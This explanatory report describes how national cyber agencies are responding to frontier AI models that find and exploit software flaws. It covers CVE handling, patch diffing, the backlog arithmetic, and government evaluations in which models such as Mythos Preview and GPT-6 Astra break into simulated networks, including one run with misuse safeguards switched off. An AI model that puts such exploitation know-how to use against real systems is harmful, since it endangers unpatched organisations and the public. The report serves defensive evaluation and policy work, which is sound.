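# How national cyber agencies are preparing defenders for frontier AI

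## How a software flaw is found, exploited and fixed

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, can find security flaws in software and write code to exploit them. Since April 2026, national cyber agencies, the government bodies that help protect a country's computer systems, have warned that defenders will have more flaws to fix and less time to fix each one. The agencies' advice and orders build on an older system in which researchers, software makers, the bodies that assign flaws identifying numbers, and the organisations that run the software each handle one stage of dealing with a flaw.

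### From discovery to a CVE number

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) limit the term to flaws that affect security, for example by giving an attacker more access or making a service less available. A product does not count as vulnerable merely because its maker no longer supports it.

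Suppose several thousand companies run the same file-transfer server, and a flaw in it lets a stranger issue commands to the machine. The finder might be an independent researcher, an engineer at the vendor (the company that makes the software), a criminal, or any of these people working with an AI model. The flaw is a zero-day, a vulnerability that somebody found or first exploited before there was a fix. A criminal would keep quiet and write an exploit, which is working code or a procedure that turns the flaw into access or damage. A researcher would more likely write to the vendor. The two often agree on a date for going public and on an embargo, a period in which neither publishes anything while the vendor prepares a fix. These steps are customary, and the CVE Program lists them as common elements of disclosure policies but doesn't require any particular policy.

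Around the time of disclosure, the flaw receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, a public identifier such as CVE-2004-2761 that lets everyone refer to the same flaw. A CVE Numbering Authority assigns the number. This is often the vendor, which has the right of first refusal over flaws in its own products. If the flaw is already public and the vendor declines or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising body in the CVE programme decides whether the flaw is real and, if it is, directs another authority to assign the number. An authority that discloses a flaw to which it has assigned a number should publish the full record within 24 hours and must do so within 72.

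The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the American civilian cyber agency, sponsors the programme, and the non-profit MITRE Corporation operates the centre that runs it, according to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*. The US standards institute NIST maintains the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which typically has a new record within an hour. NVD staff then add severity scores and lists of affected products, and the time this takes depends partly on how many records arrive together. Since 2024 CISA has also added its own assessments to the public records, a project it explains in *Unlocking Vulnrichment*.

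CVE counts understate the number of software flaws. Numbering authorities generally do not assign CVEs to flaws in software that was never publicly available, so a payments program that a bank built for its own use can have many flaws and no CVEs. They are also not allowed to assign a CVE to a flaw that nobody expects to make public.

### The patch and the exposure window

The vendor's engineers reproduce the flaw, change the code, test the change and release it as a patch. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, observed that AI also lets maintainers understand reports, write patches and deploy fixes much faster. The patch protects the companies that run the server only once they install it. Each company has to find its copies of the server, check that the update does not break anything else, and often schedule a restart. Remediation, the general word for removing the risk, can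 also mean changing the configuration or retiring the machine. Where no patch exists yet, CISA recommends a workaround, a manual change that protects the system temporarily, rather than leaving the product open to attack.

Each system has its own exposure window, which is the time an attacker can reach it through a flaw before the owner fixes the flaw or shields the system. If the vendor of the file-transfer server releases its patch on a Monday, a company that installs it that night closes its window within hours, but one that waits for its quarterly maintenance weekend may leave it open for three months.

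Those three months are more dangerous than the three months before the patch, because attackers can study the patch. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, called patch diffing. The attacker compares the old and new versions of the software, finds the lines or instructions that changed, and works backwards to the flaw the change was meant to remove. The attacker then writes an exploit for machines that have not yet been updated. A flaw that is public but patched on only some machines is called an N-day.

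Patch diffing used to take scarce experts weeks. The WannaCry attack of 2017, in which malicious software spread between Windows computers, came 59 days after Microsoft fixed the flaw it exploited. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit. Xiao and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic tested how quickly AI models could do this work. They gave several of the company's models 18 recent security fixes to the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, including the changed code, but no internet access. Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the test, triggered the flaw in 14 cases and built a working exploit in eight. The first exploit took just under an hour. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had published that fix in its source code 18 days before it released the browser version containing it.

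The same researchers then tested Mythos Preview on 21 flaws in the core of Windows, where an attacker sees only compiled programs, not source code. It produced eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at a total cost of $15,700 in usage fees. For comparison, Microsoft's managed update service, Windows Autopatch, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of the devices in a fleet and doesn't force a restart until day 11.

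The experiment covered only one step of an attack, writing the exploit. A real attacker must also find unpatched targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The Firefox tests also ran against the JavaScript engine alone, not the full browser. Still, writing the exploit was the step that most depended on rare skill, and monthly release schedules made sense only while it was slow. Vendors can respond by releasing updates more often, as Mozilla has done by moving its small updates from monthly to roughly weekly. Holding patches back would leave the flaw in every installed copy for someone else to find.

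### Deciding which flaws come first

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives each flaw a severity score of up to 10. The non-profit organisation FIRST owns the standard, and NVD sorts the scores into bands: low up to 3.9, medium from 4.0 to 6.9, high from 7.0 to 8.9 and critical from 9.0. The base score reflects factors such as how easily an attacker can use the flaw and how much harm would follow. According to FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), the base score measures severity, not risk, and organisations should not use it alone. They can refine it with information about current threats and their own systems.

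In *BOD 22-01*, a 2021 directive, CISA gave two reasons for looking beyond the base score. First, attackers had publicly exploited fewer than 4% of all numbered flaws, and many "critical" ones had never been used in a known attack. Second, attackers chained lower-scoring flaws together, using one to get a foothold and others to widen their control. Half of the exploited flaws came under attack within two days of disclosure, though that figure presumably includes zero-days already in use. These figures predate current AI models, and the share of flaws exploited may rise if exploits become easier to write.

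The Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute created with CISA in 2019, leads to a decision where CVSS leads to a number. An analyst answers a fixed series of questions, and each answer selects the next branch of a tree. In the version that CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* sets out, the answers concern five things:

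- whether anyone is exploiting the flaw
- how much control an exploit gives
- whether attackers can automate the attack
- how far essential services depend on the product
- what harm the public could suffer

Each branch ends in one of four decisions. "Track" means patching on the normal schedule, and "Track*" means the same with closer monitoring. "Attend" means supervisors get involved and the patch goes in sooner than usual. "Act" means the organisation's leadership gets involved and the patch goes in as soon as possible.

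The answers have to mean the same thing to every analyst. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* supplies definitions for a tree built for CISA's newest directive. A flaw is automatable if attackers can reliably automate the first four steps of an attack, which are reconnaissance, preparing the exploit, delivering it and running it. Its technical impact is total if the exploit gives complete control of the software or discloses all the information on the system. If criminals begin to use the file-transfer flaw, its CVSS base score stays the same, but the answer about exploitation changes, which can make the decision more urgent.

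Both methods depend on human estimates of difficulty, which can go out of date. Microsoft had marked 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in the Anthropic experiment as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of the 14 and gained full control of the machine through one marked "unlikely".

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog lists flaws that attackers have already used. CISA adds a flaw if it has a CVE number, if reliable evidence shows exploitation in real attacks, and if there is a clear remedy, such as a vendor's update. A failed attempt counts as exploitation, even one against a honeypot, a decoy machine that defenders set up to attract attackers. Scanning for the flaw does not count, and neither does a researcher's demonstration code. Because someone has to attack a system, and someone else has to notice, before CISA can list a flaw, the catalog lags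 behind attackers. A flaw would not qualify if an AI model had written an exploit for it but nobody had yet used that exploit. ExecutiveGov reports that CISA revoked the directive that established the catalog, BOD 22-01, when it issued a new one in June 2026. The catalog remains in use and helps set federal repair deadlines under the new directive.

### The backlog rule

Ranking settles the order of the work. Whether a team keeps up depends on a simple sum:

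backlog at the end of the month = backlog at the start + flaws arriving − flaws fixed

Remediation capacity is the number of flaws that an organisation or vendor can fix safely in a given time. In an invented example, a team can fix 400 flaws a month. When 350 new flaws arrive each month, the team can fix them all along with 50 older ones. If arrivals rise to 900, the backlog grows by 500 a month. If the team fixes the oldest flaws first, each new flaw then waits longer than the one before it.

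| Months at 900 arrivals | Backlog | Wait for a flaw arriving now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 1.25 months |
| 3 | 1,500 | 3.75 months |
| 6 | 3,000 | 7.5 months |
| 12 | 6,000 | 15 months |

The last column is the backlog divided by 400, which is roughly how much time the flaw adds to the system's exposure window. That time grows even though the team works as fast as before.

Good ranking changes which flaws wait. If the team can safely put off 540 of the 900, it can deal with the other 360 promptly and still have capacity for 40 of those it put off. The backlog still grows by 500 a month, but the growth is now all in flaws that the team judged less urgent. This is tolerable only as long as that judgement is right and attackers do not turn to the flaws left waiting.

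The work per flaw varies more than the sum suggests. One update can fix many flaws (15 of those in the Anthropic experiment came from a single Firefox release), while one awkward industrial controller can occupy a team for weeks. The rule also applies twice, first to the vendor that must write the fixes and then to every customer that must install them. Extra staff at the customer can't speed up a fix that the vendor hasn't yet written.

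### The agencies and what they can order

Britain's agency is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence service GCHQ. New Zealand's agency has the same name. Australia has the Australian Signals Directorate, which includes the Australian Cyber Security Centre, and Canada has the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. These agencies and CISA are called the Five Eyes agencies, named after the five countries' intelligence alliance. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore is not part of that alliance.

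Most organisations are not required to follow the advice these agencies publish. A typical example is *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026), which New Zealand's NCSC issued on 23 April. The NCSC recommends that organisations review their defences, suggests questions for senior leaders to ask their security teams, such as how they would manage if they had to patch more often, and tells network defenders to patch frequently, starting with systems exposed to the internet. Singapore is a partial exception because its Cybersecurity Act of 2018 allows the head of its cyber agency to give directions to owners of critical infrastructure.

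Under the U.S. Code (2024), the Secretary of Homeland Security, whose department includes CISA, may issue binding operational directives (BODs), which are compulsory instructions to federal agencies on protecting their information and systems. The Secretary may also issue emergency directives when a known or reasonably suspected threat is serious enough. The head of each agency is responsible for complying, including for systems that contractors run on the agency's behalf. CISA's stated practice under BOD 22-01 was to grant no waivers. These powers do not cover national security systems or certain systems of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

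The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, ranks above CISA in this arrangement. Its director sets information security policy for federal agencies, so OMB can make its own rules for the same agencies. The director also oversees their compliance and can revise or repeal a directive that conflicts with that policy.

Neither office can use these powers to order a private hospital, a city government or a software vendor to patch anything. CISA (2026) announced its newest directive on 10 June, requiring federal agencies to comply and offering the contents to everyone else as "practical tools".

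## Britain's warning of a wave of patches

In January 2024, analysts at Britain's NCSC expected AI to help attackers mainly with phishing, which means using fraudulent messages to obtain passwords or access. By May 2026 the agency was telling every organisation to prepare for a "patch wave", a surge of security updates, because skilled people using AI could now find and exploit large numbers of long-standing flaws.

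### The forecasts of 2024 and 2025

NCSC analysts express likelihood using a "probability yardstick", a list of terms that each stand for a range of probabilities. In rising order, the terms include "remote chance", "unlikely", "realistic possibility", "likely", "highly likely" and "almost certain". Because the terms are fixed, readers can compare forecasts.

In January 2024 the NCSC published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, a forecast for the next two years. It said AI would "almost certainly" increase the number of attacks and the harm they did. Novices would gain the most, in phishing and similar tricks. With exploits and malware, the best-resourced states had only a "realistic possibility" of gaining from AI, and organised criminal groups would gain very little. Finding new flaws would still depend on human experts. The agency still thought AI "highly likely" to make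 work harder for the people who install patches, because attackers would find unpatched machines more quickly.

The analysts explicitly assumed that no significant breakthrough towards AI that transforms society would occur in those two years. They added that such a breakthrough could have significant consequences for zero-days and exploits.

In May 2025 the NCSC published a second forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. This one focused on software flaws.

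| Subject | January 2024 forecast | May 2025 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Overall threat | AI will "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks | AI will "almost certainly" make parts of an intrusion more effective and attacks more frequent |
| Finding flaws and writing exploits | AI is "likely" to help, but the gain is "highly likely" to stay with attackers who are already capable | "Highly likely" to be the most significant development in AI and cyber security |
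| Time defenders have to patch | AI is "highly likely" to add to the pressure | Already down to days, and AI will "almost certainly" reduce it further |
| Advanced uses of AI | "Unlikely" before 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks are "unlikely" before 2027 |

The agency's overall judgement barely changed between the two assessments, but it revised its view of how the harm would come about and was now more confident that patching would be the weak point. It also predicted that there would "almost certainly" be a "digital divide" between systems that kept pace with AI-assisted attackers and a large number that did not, because it saw only a "remote chance" that everyone would have AI for defence by 2027. However, it expected that skilled attackers would still have to direct the work themselves.

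### Claude Mythos Preview and the government's response

The 2025 forecast warned that "technical surprise is likely". Eleven months later, on 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that wrote exploits from Firefox and Windows patches in the experiment by Xiao and colleagues. According to the law firm Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic said the model had found thousands of zero-days in critical software. Anthropic did not release the model to the public at first. It gave selected technology, security and financial companies and open-source organisations access through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

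Organisations outside the project had reason to worry even if it succeeded. Each flaw a partner fixed would become a patch that its customers needed to install and attackers could study. The head start would last only until other people got a similar model. Clyde & Co noted that by June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that pass certain cyber security requests to a different model.

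The British government responded on 15 April with an open letter to business leaders. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, wrote that the most serious attacks had relied on a few highly skilled criminals, and that AI models were becoming able to do the same work. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* reports that Kendall based this on tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines frontier models. AISI had found Mythos Preview "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had previously assessed. Kendall also pointed out that OpenAI had just expanded its own restricted-access programme for security work, so the change did not depend on one company.

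In a post published alongside the letter and quoted by The Record, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, wrote that AI would increasingly expose organisations that have neglected their security. He added that defenders who used the technology well could also detect attacks and respond to them better. The government's announcement, which Wired-Gov carried as *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, directed readers to an NCSC post on why cyber defenders need to be ready for frontier AI. It recommended the same precautions against AI-driven attacks as against any others.

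The NCSC and the institute argued for defensive uses in a joint post that spring. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists the uses as strengthening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response to an attack. The Bank of England, the Treasury and the financial regulator, the FCA, were blunter about the danger. They told firms in a joint statement that current models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost.

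### What the AI Security Institute measured

Much of the official concern rested on two kinds of tests by the institute. In one, a model gets a self-contained task, such as breaking into one web application. In the other, it attacks a "cyber range", a simulated network where it must carry out a long series of steps on different machines.

The range called "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to complete, from surveying the network to taking full control of it. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Models start with access to the network, and each attempt has a budget of 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude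 Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

That network had no security staff or defensive software, and the test did not penalize a model for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but that the test could not show whether it could attack well-defended ones.

The results on industrial control systems, the computers that run physical equipment, were weaker. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes the institute's second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on such systems in seven steps. Mythos Preview did not complete it in April, but it got stuck in the section made up of ordinary office technology, so the failure was little evidence of its skill with industrial equipment. In May, a later version of the model finished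 "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts and "The Last Ones" in six of ten. With so few attempts, the difference is too small to show that industrial systems are harder for AI.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it was the second model to do so, and that the institute took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one model family.

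#### The rate of improvement

The institute tracks progress with the 80% time horizon. Its staff estimate how long a human expert would need for each of the self-contained tasks, then calculate the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes. The institute limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time, so the results understate what a model could do with more.

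In November 2025 the institute estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, according to its paper *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures AI on general software engineering, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

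Other accounts round the institute's figure in different directions. The government's announcement of the open letter put the doubling time at four months, and CyberScoop put it at about five. The choice makes a noticeable difference over a year, because

growth in one year = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

A doubling time of five months gives growth of 5.3 times in a year, 4.7 months gives 5.9 times, and four months gives 8 times. The old figure of eight months gives 2.8 times. The announcement also said that "capabilities" were doubling, but the institute had measured only the length of the tasks in one set of tests.

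Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above the 4.7-month trend, but the tests could not show how far above. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview succeeded at all six every time. The institute said it was too early to know whether the two models marked a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

#### The cost of an attempt

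An attacker who can afford many attempts does not need a model that succeeds every time. In July 2026 the institute estimated that one full attempt at a range cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives lower figures for two models whose weights anyone can download, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 did about as well on "The Last Ones" as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse.

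Open-weight models matter to defenders because users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor or withdraw the copies. Across its tests, the institute found that the two models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute did not assume that open models would match Mythos Preview's jump as quickly.

#### The hardened network

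The institute's latest result, published on 1 December 2026, comes from "Zero Energy", a simulated company network that it built with the security firm SpecterOps. The NCSC helped review the design. Unlike "The Last Ones", the network has no deliberately planted attack route. It has three separately managed groups of Windows accounts and machines, encrypted or signed internal traffic, automated protection on individual computers, and a dedicated workstation for administrators. The models had a connection to the network but no working accounts on it. Their goal was to obtain the stored, scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research department.

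Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

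Several features of the test made the attack easier than it might be elsewhere. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off, and a Windows feature that isolates stored credentials was also off because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the network's router let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they did not have to break into the outer ones first. No person or AI system was watching for intruders and responding. However, the institute noted that a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results.

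The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. That view is in tension with the 2025 forecast that fully automated advanced attacks were "unlikely" before 2027 and that skilled attackers would have to stay involved. The test does not refute the forecast, because it had neither a human attacker nor human defenders. But by October frontier models had also broken into real organisations, including governments, during testing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Haigh advised organisations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier, and expected open-weight models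 to match the Astra models' cyber abilities during 2027.

### What the NCSC advised

The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, published the patch-wave post on 1 May 2026, between the institute's first results and the June joint statement by the Five Eyes agencies. Whitehouse began with technical debt, the insecure or outdated code that builds up when companies put short-term gains ahead of resilience. People with enough skill were now using AI to exploit this debt "at scale and at pace", Whitehouse wrote, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK’s NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’*. The agency therefore expected a "forced correction" in every kind of software, with makers quickly repairing problems they had left for years.

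"Expect" is not a term on the yardstick, but Whitehouse told organisations to prepare for "when" the wave arrived, which suggests little doubt that it would. Like the 2025 forecast, though, the warning still assumes a skilled human attacker. Whitehouse did not claim that AI was finding and exploiting flaws unaided.

Under the advice, organisations should first find out which of their systems attackers can reach from the internet, and begin patching there. They should then work inwards, through cloud services to the machines on their own premises. If they cannot update everything, they should prioritise internet-facing systems, then critical security systems. Exposed systems come first because a real attacker has to get into the network, and a flaw in one of those systems is one way to do it. In the institute's April test, Mythos Preview started with that access.

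Next, organisations should turn on automatic updates wherever a supplier offers them, and preferably hot patching, which fixes a program while it is running and so avoids a restart. The same staff can then clear more of the backlog, without waiting for a maintenance weekend.

Some systems cannot update automatically, or are too important to be allowed to. The NCSC recommends ranking updates for these systems by risk, for example with SSVC, the decision tree that CISA also uses. Managers have to accept in advance that more frequent updates will cause some disruption. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, particularly in an internet-facing system, organisations should install the patch ahead of schedule.

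Ranking doesn't help with products that their makers no longer support, because flaws found in them may never be patched. The NCSC advises bringing these systems back into support or replacing them. It also asked software makers to use programming methods that rule out common memory errors and to contain the damage when one part of a program fails. Larger organisations should also check that their suppliers are ready for the wave.

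#### From days to hours

The agency now advises fixing flaws much faster than it used to. Its earlier guidance suggested installing routine updates within five days on internet-facing systems and within a week for operating systems and applications, according to The Stack. In December 2026 Haigh advised organisations to find and address flaws in internet-connected systems "within hours, not days". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Haigh acknowledged none of the measures were new, only the urgency. Systems that their owners cannot scan, patch or monitor should come off the internet.

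A deadline of hours leaves little time for testing. Help Net Security's *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026), a trade column published on 4 December, advises companies to try every update on less important machines first, and calls outages from badly tested patches a "self-induced threat". As an example, it describes a fault on 12 and 13 November that cut off Microsoft 365, an online office suite, for about 80% of its customers. Microsoft traced the fault to a July update that had worked until demand rose above the level in the original tests.

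That case supports the column's general warning about updates, but it is a poor argument for waiting a few days before installing a patch, because the fault took four months to appear. Being able to reverse the update quickly, or installing it on a small group of machines first, would have limited the harm. An organisation that can do both can come much closer to the NCSC's target without taking a big risk on every patch.

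### The flood of CVEs

By the end of 2026 there was more to patch. The trade column counted 1,093 CVEs in Microsoft's November updates, the third month in a row with 1,000 or more. Microsoft rated 63 of them critical, and attackers were already exploiting one. The column put the 2026 total for the whole software industry at over 95,000, about double that of 2025, with most of the discoveries in the last six months, and attributed the increase to AI. One well-documented example is Mozilla, which in April announced fixes for 271 Firefox flaws found with Mythos Preview, compared with 22 found with the previous Claude model, as a security executive told Computer Weekly.

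The totals come from a columnist, not from Microsoft's advisories or the CVE Program's records, and they are not fully consistent. The column also gives the increase as 114%, which would put the 2025 total at about 44,000, whereas a doubling would put it at about 47,500. Either way, the rise is large enough to show that the wave Whitehouse predicted in May had arrived, though the figures are not reliable enough to measure it exactly.

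Estimates of the extra work depend on whether one counts CVEs or patches. CVEs rose by 114%, while the number of patches in the catalogue of Ivanti, which sells patch-management software, rose by 22%. A CVE may create no extra work for an administrator if its fix arrives in an update that was already due. If a hypothetical team can handle 400 items a month and used to receive 350, it would now receive 749 if its work grew in line with CVEs, and its backlog would increase by 349 a month. If its work grew in line with patches, it would receive 427, and the backlog would increase by 27 a month. A team that ranks every CVE separately is closer to the first case, and one that installs updates automatically is closer to the second. This makes the NCSC's preference for automation more sensible than its talk of a wave might suggest.

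Even 22% understates the change, because the column compares most of one year with the whole of the year before, and the growth came late. Updates also arrive more often. Mozilla, for example, now issues major releases every two weeks.

#### Whether more CVEs mean more danger

A new CVE usually identifies a flaw that has been in the software for some time. That is presumably true of most of the flaws behind the 2026 figures, which anyone with enough skill might have found earlier. When a vendor fixes a flaw and its customers install the patch, those customers are safer, but the CVE count rises. The count would therefore be frighteningly high in a year when defenders did everything right with Mythos Preview.

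Customers who do not install a patch are in more danger after its release than before, so more of November's 1,093 flaws may still be exploited. Only one had been exploited when the column appeared, less than a month after the updates, and nobody can yet say how many others will be attacked. Microsoft rated about 6% of the flaws critical, but that share is not a reliable guide to how many will be attacked, because attackers also combine less severe flaws.

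The column's figure for exploits comes closer to measuring danger. It rose by 70%, less than the number of CVEs, so there were about a fifth fewer exploits per CVE than in 2025. Defenders may have been finding flaws faster than attackers could use them, or attackers may simply have been late. It is unclear from the column whether the figure counts real attacks or published exploit code, much of which is never used in an attack. Either way, exploits rose by more than patches, which increased by 22%.

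CVE counts also miss the flaws that attackers keep to themselves and most flaws in software built in-house. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Britain's Government Cyber Coordination Centre used frontier AI at a series of internal events to find over 400 flaws in public sector systems, which staff then patched. Some of these may have been in software built in-house and missing from CVE counts.

The length of the exposure window is a better guide to danger than any of these counts, and the government has published one figure for it. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a central monitoring service had helped cut the time to fix known weaknesses in government systems from 50 days to eight. This large improvement came from an organisation that the NCSC advises directly. Eight days is still longer than the five in the NCSC's old guidance for internet-facing systems, and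 far longer than the hours that Haigh asked for in December.

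## The Five Eyes statement and the advisories around it

On 22 June 2026, the heads of six cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes countries told business leaders that AI was changing cyber risk too quickly for them to leave the subject to technical staff. Their three-page statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), followed more than ten weeks of separate national advisories. The advisories are more specific, and they differ on how much testing an organisation should give up to patch faster, a question the joint statement leaves open.

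Richard Horne signed for Britain's NCSC, Stephanie Crowe for the Australian Cyber Security Centre, Rajiv Gupta for the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and Catriona Robinson for New Zealand's NCSC. Two officials signed for the United States. Nick Andersen is the acting director of CISA, and David Imbordino leads the cyber security directorate of the National Security Agency, the country's signals intelligence service.

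### A timeline of months

The signatories predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They cited no test and gave none of the probabilities that the NCSC uses in its own forecasts, so the prediction would be hard to disprove.

They also made the narrower claim that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date within months. The AI Security Institute's measurements support this. At the pace those measurements imply, a company that reviews its risks once a year will face models at each review that can handle tasks nearly six times as long as at the previous one.

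The agencies asked leaders to assess the risk and settle who is accountable for it, to put basic security first, to give their security chiefs authority and resources, and to stay involved as the threat changes. Boards should be confident that their defences would work in a real incident. The statement then lists five actions:

- disconnect or isolate systems that do not need outside access
- speed up patching
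- deal with systems that their makers no longer support
- limit who can reach critical systems, and check logins more strictly
- rehearse the response to a breach, so that staff can contain it quickly

There are no deadlines or targets.

The signatories also urged organisations to use AI for defence, just after almost all companies had lost access to some of the strongest models. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the Trump administration had barred Anthropic from offering its Mythos and Fable models to foreign users, and that Anthropic had frozen almost all access worldwide. The Australian Signals Directorate has since advised that organisations can manage without these models. It recommends "harnesses", software that coordinates AI tools so that they plan tasks and check results. Harnesses can get strong results from widely available models, and attackers can use them too.

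### What the national advisories add

Singapore's officials were more careful about evidence. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026), dated 15 April, warned that the models could "reportedly" cut the time needed to find a flaw and build an exploit from months to hours. The agency had no indication yet that anyone was misusing this ability, and it noted that developers might fix bugs faster too. By June the Five Eyes agencies were saying that adversaries already used AI to move faster. The two claims are compatible, because Singapore was describing the newest models' ability to find and exploit software flaws, while the Five Eyes claim would also cover a criminal who drafts phishing messages with an ordinary chatbot.

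The Singaporean agency also separated immediate steps from longer-term work, which the June statement does not do. It advised organisations to immediately fix critical and high-severity flaws on their internet-facing systems, require a second proof of identity from administrators, remove unused accounts, and disconnect from the internet any development or test systems they cannot secure. The longer-term work includes dividing the network into segments so that an intruder cannot move freely, monitoring the likely routes of attack, and shortening the whole patch cycle.

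#### How far attackers lag behind

Australia revised its advice as evidence came in. In an assessment first published on 30 April, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned that it was "no longer safe" to assume hostile actors would lag many months behind the best models. By then, researchers had used cheap open-weight models to reproduce many of Mythos Preview's techniques for finding flaws. ENISA (2026), the European Union's cyber security agency, was less alarmed in July. It expected open-weight models to reach a similar level within nine to 12 months, but added that experts could already get comparable results from existing models.

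The British institute's estimate that open-weight models trail by four to seven months falls between these positions. Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack, and a cheap model that is good at finding flaws may still be unable to carry out a whole intrusion.

The Australian assessment also found that AI sped up attacks without introducing new techniques, and that Mythos Preview had often failed to progress through divided or more complex networks in the British tests. It concluded that existing controls still slowed AI attackers down. That evidence was soon out of date, because later models got through both the institute's industrial range and its hardened company network. Neither network had people defending it, so active defenders may still slow AI attackers down.

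#### Working while compromised

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Frontier artificial intelligence* is more pessimistic. It tells organisations to assume that AI-driven attacks may get past preventive defences and may move faster than vendors can write patches or customers can install them. It says many organisations, especially in critical infrastructure, should therefore be ready to operate "in a compromised or disconnected state", possibly for long periods.

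For a water company, this could mean pumping safely while intruders were still in the office network, or after cutting its links to the internet and to the suppliers who maintain its equipment remotely. It would need local controls and staff who knew how to use them, and faster patching would not provide either. Operating under these conditions is also more demanding than rehearsing for incidents, which the June statement called for.

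Two days after the joint statement, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) published a follow-up that asked for less than the statement had. It wrote that AI had in some cases cut the time available to respond from days or weeks to hours, but most of its recommendations were ordinary good practice, such as prompt patching and central storage of logs. The centre also disclosed that it takes part in Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

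#### Questions for people in charge

New Zealand's NCSC gave senior leaders questions to put to their security teams. The questions cover patching, how the organisation fixes flaws in software it wrote itself, what assurance it has from suppliers, what its last practice exercise revealed, and how more resources would help. Even an executive who cannot judge a patching policy can notice that nobody has run an exercise. However, the agency did not describe what a good answer would be, which weakens the approach.

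Australia's later guidance was more prescriptive. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026), published on 6 July, tells government, critical infrastructure operators and large companies to appoint a named executive who is accountable for the risk. Separate guidance for boards followed on 5 August.

One Australian advisory is mandatory for government bodies. In Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks*, the Department of Home Affairs warns of a "vulnerability storm" but does not think that agencies need the most advanced models to stay protected. It tells them instead to meet the security rules that already apply to them, confirm which executive is accountable, and close any serious gaps. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* confirms that the advisory is mandatory and notes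 that the national audit office has previously faulted agencies over their compliance with existing patching rules, which were also binding.

### European doubts

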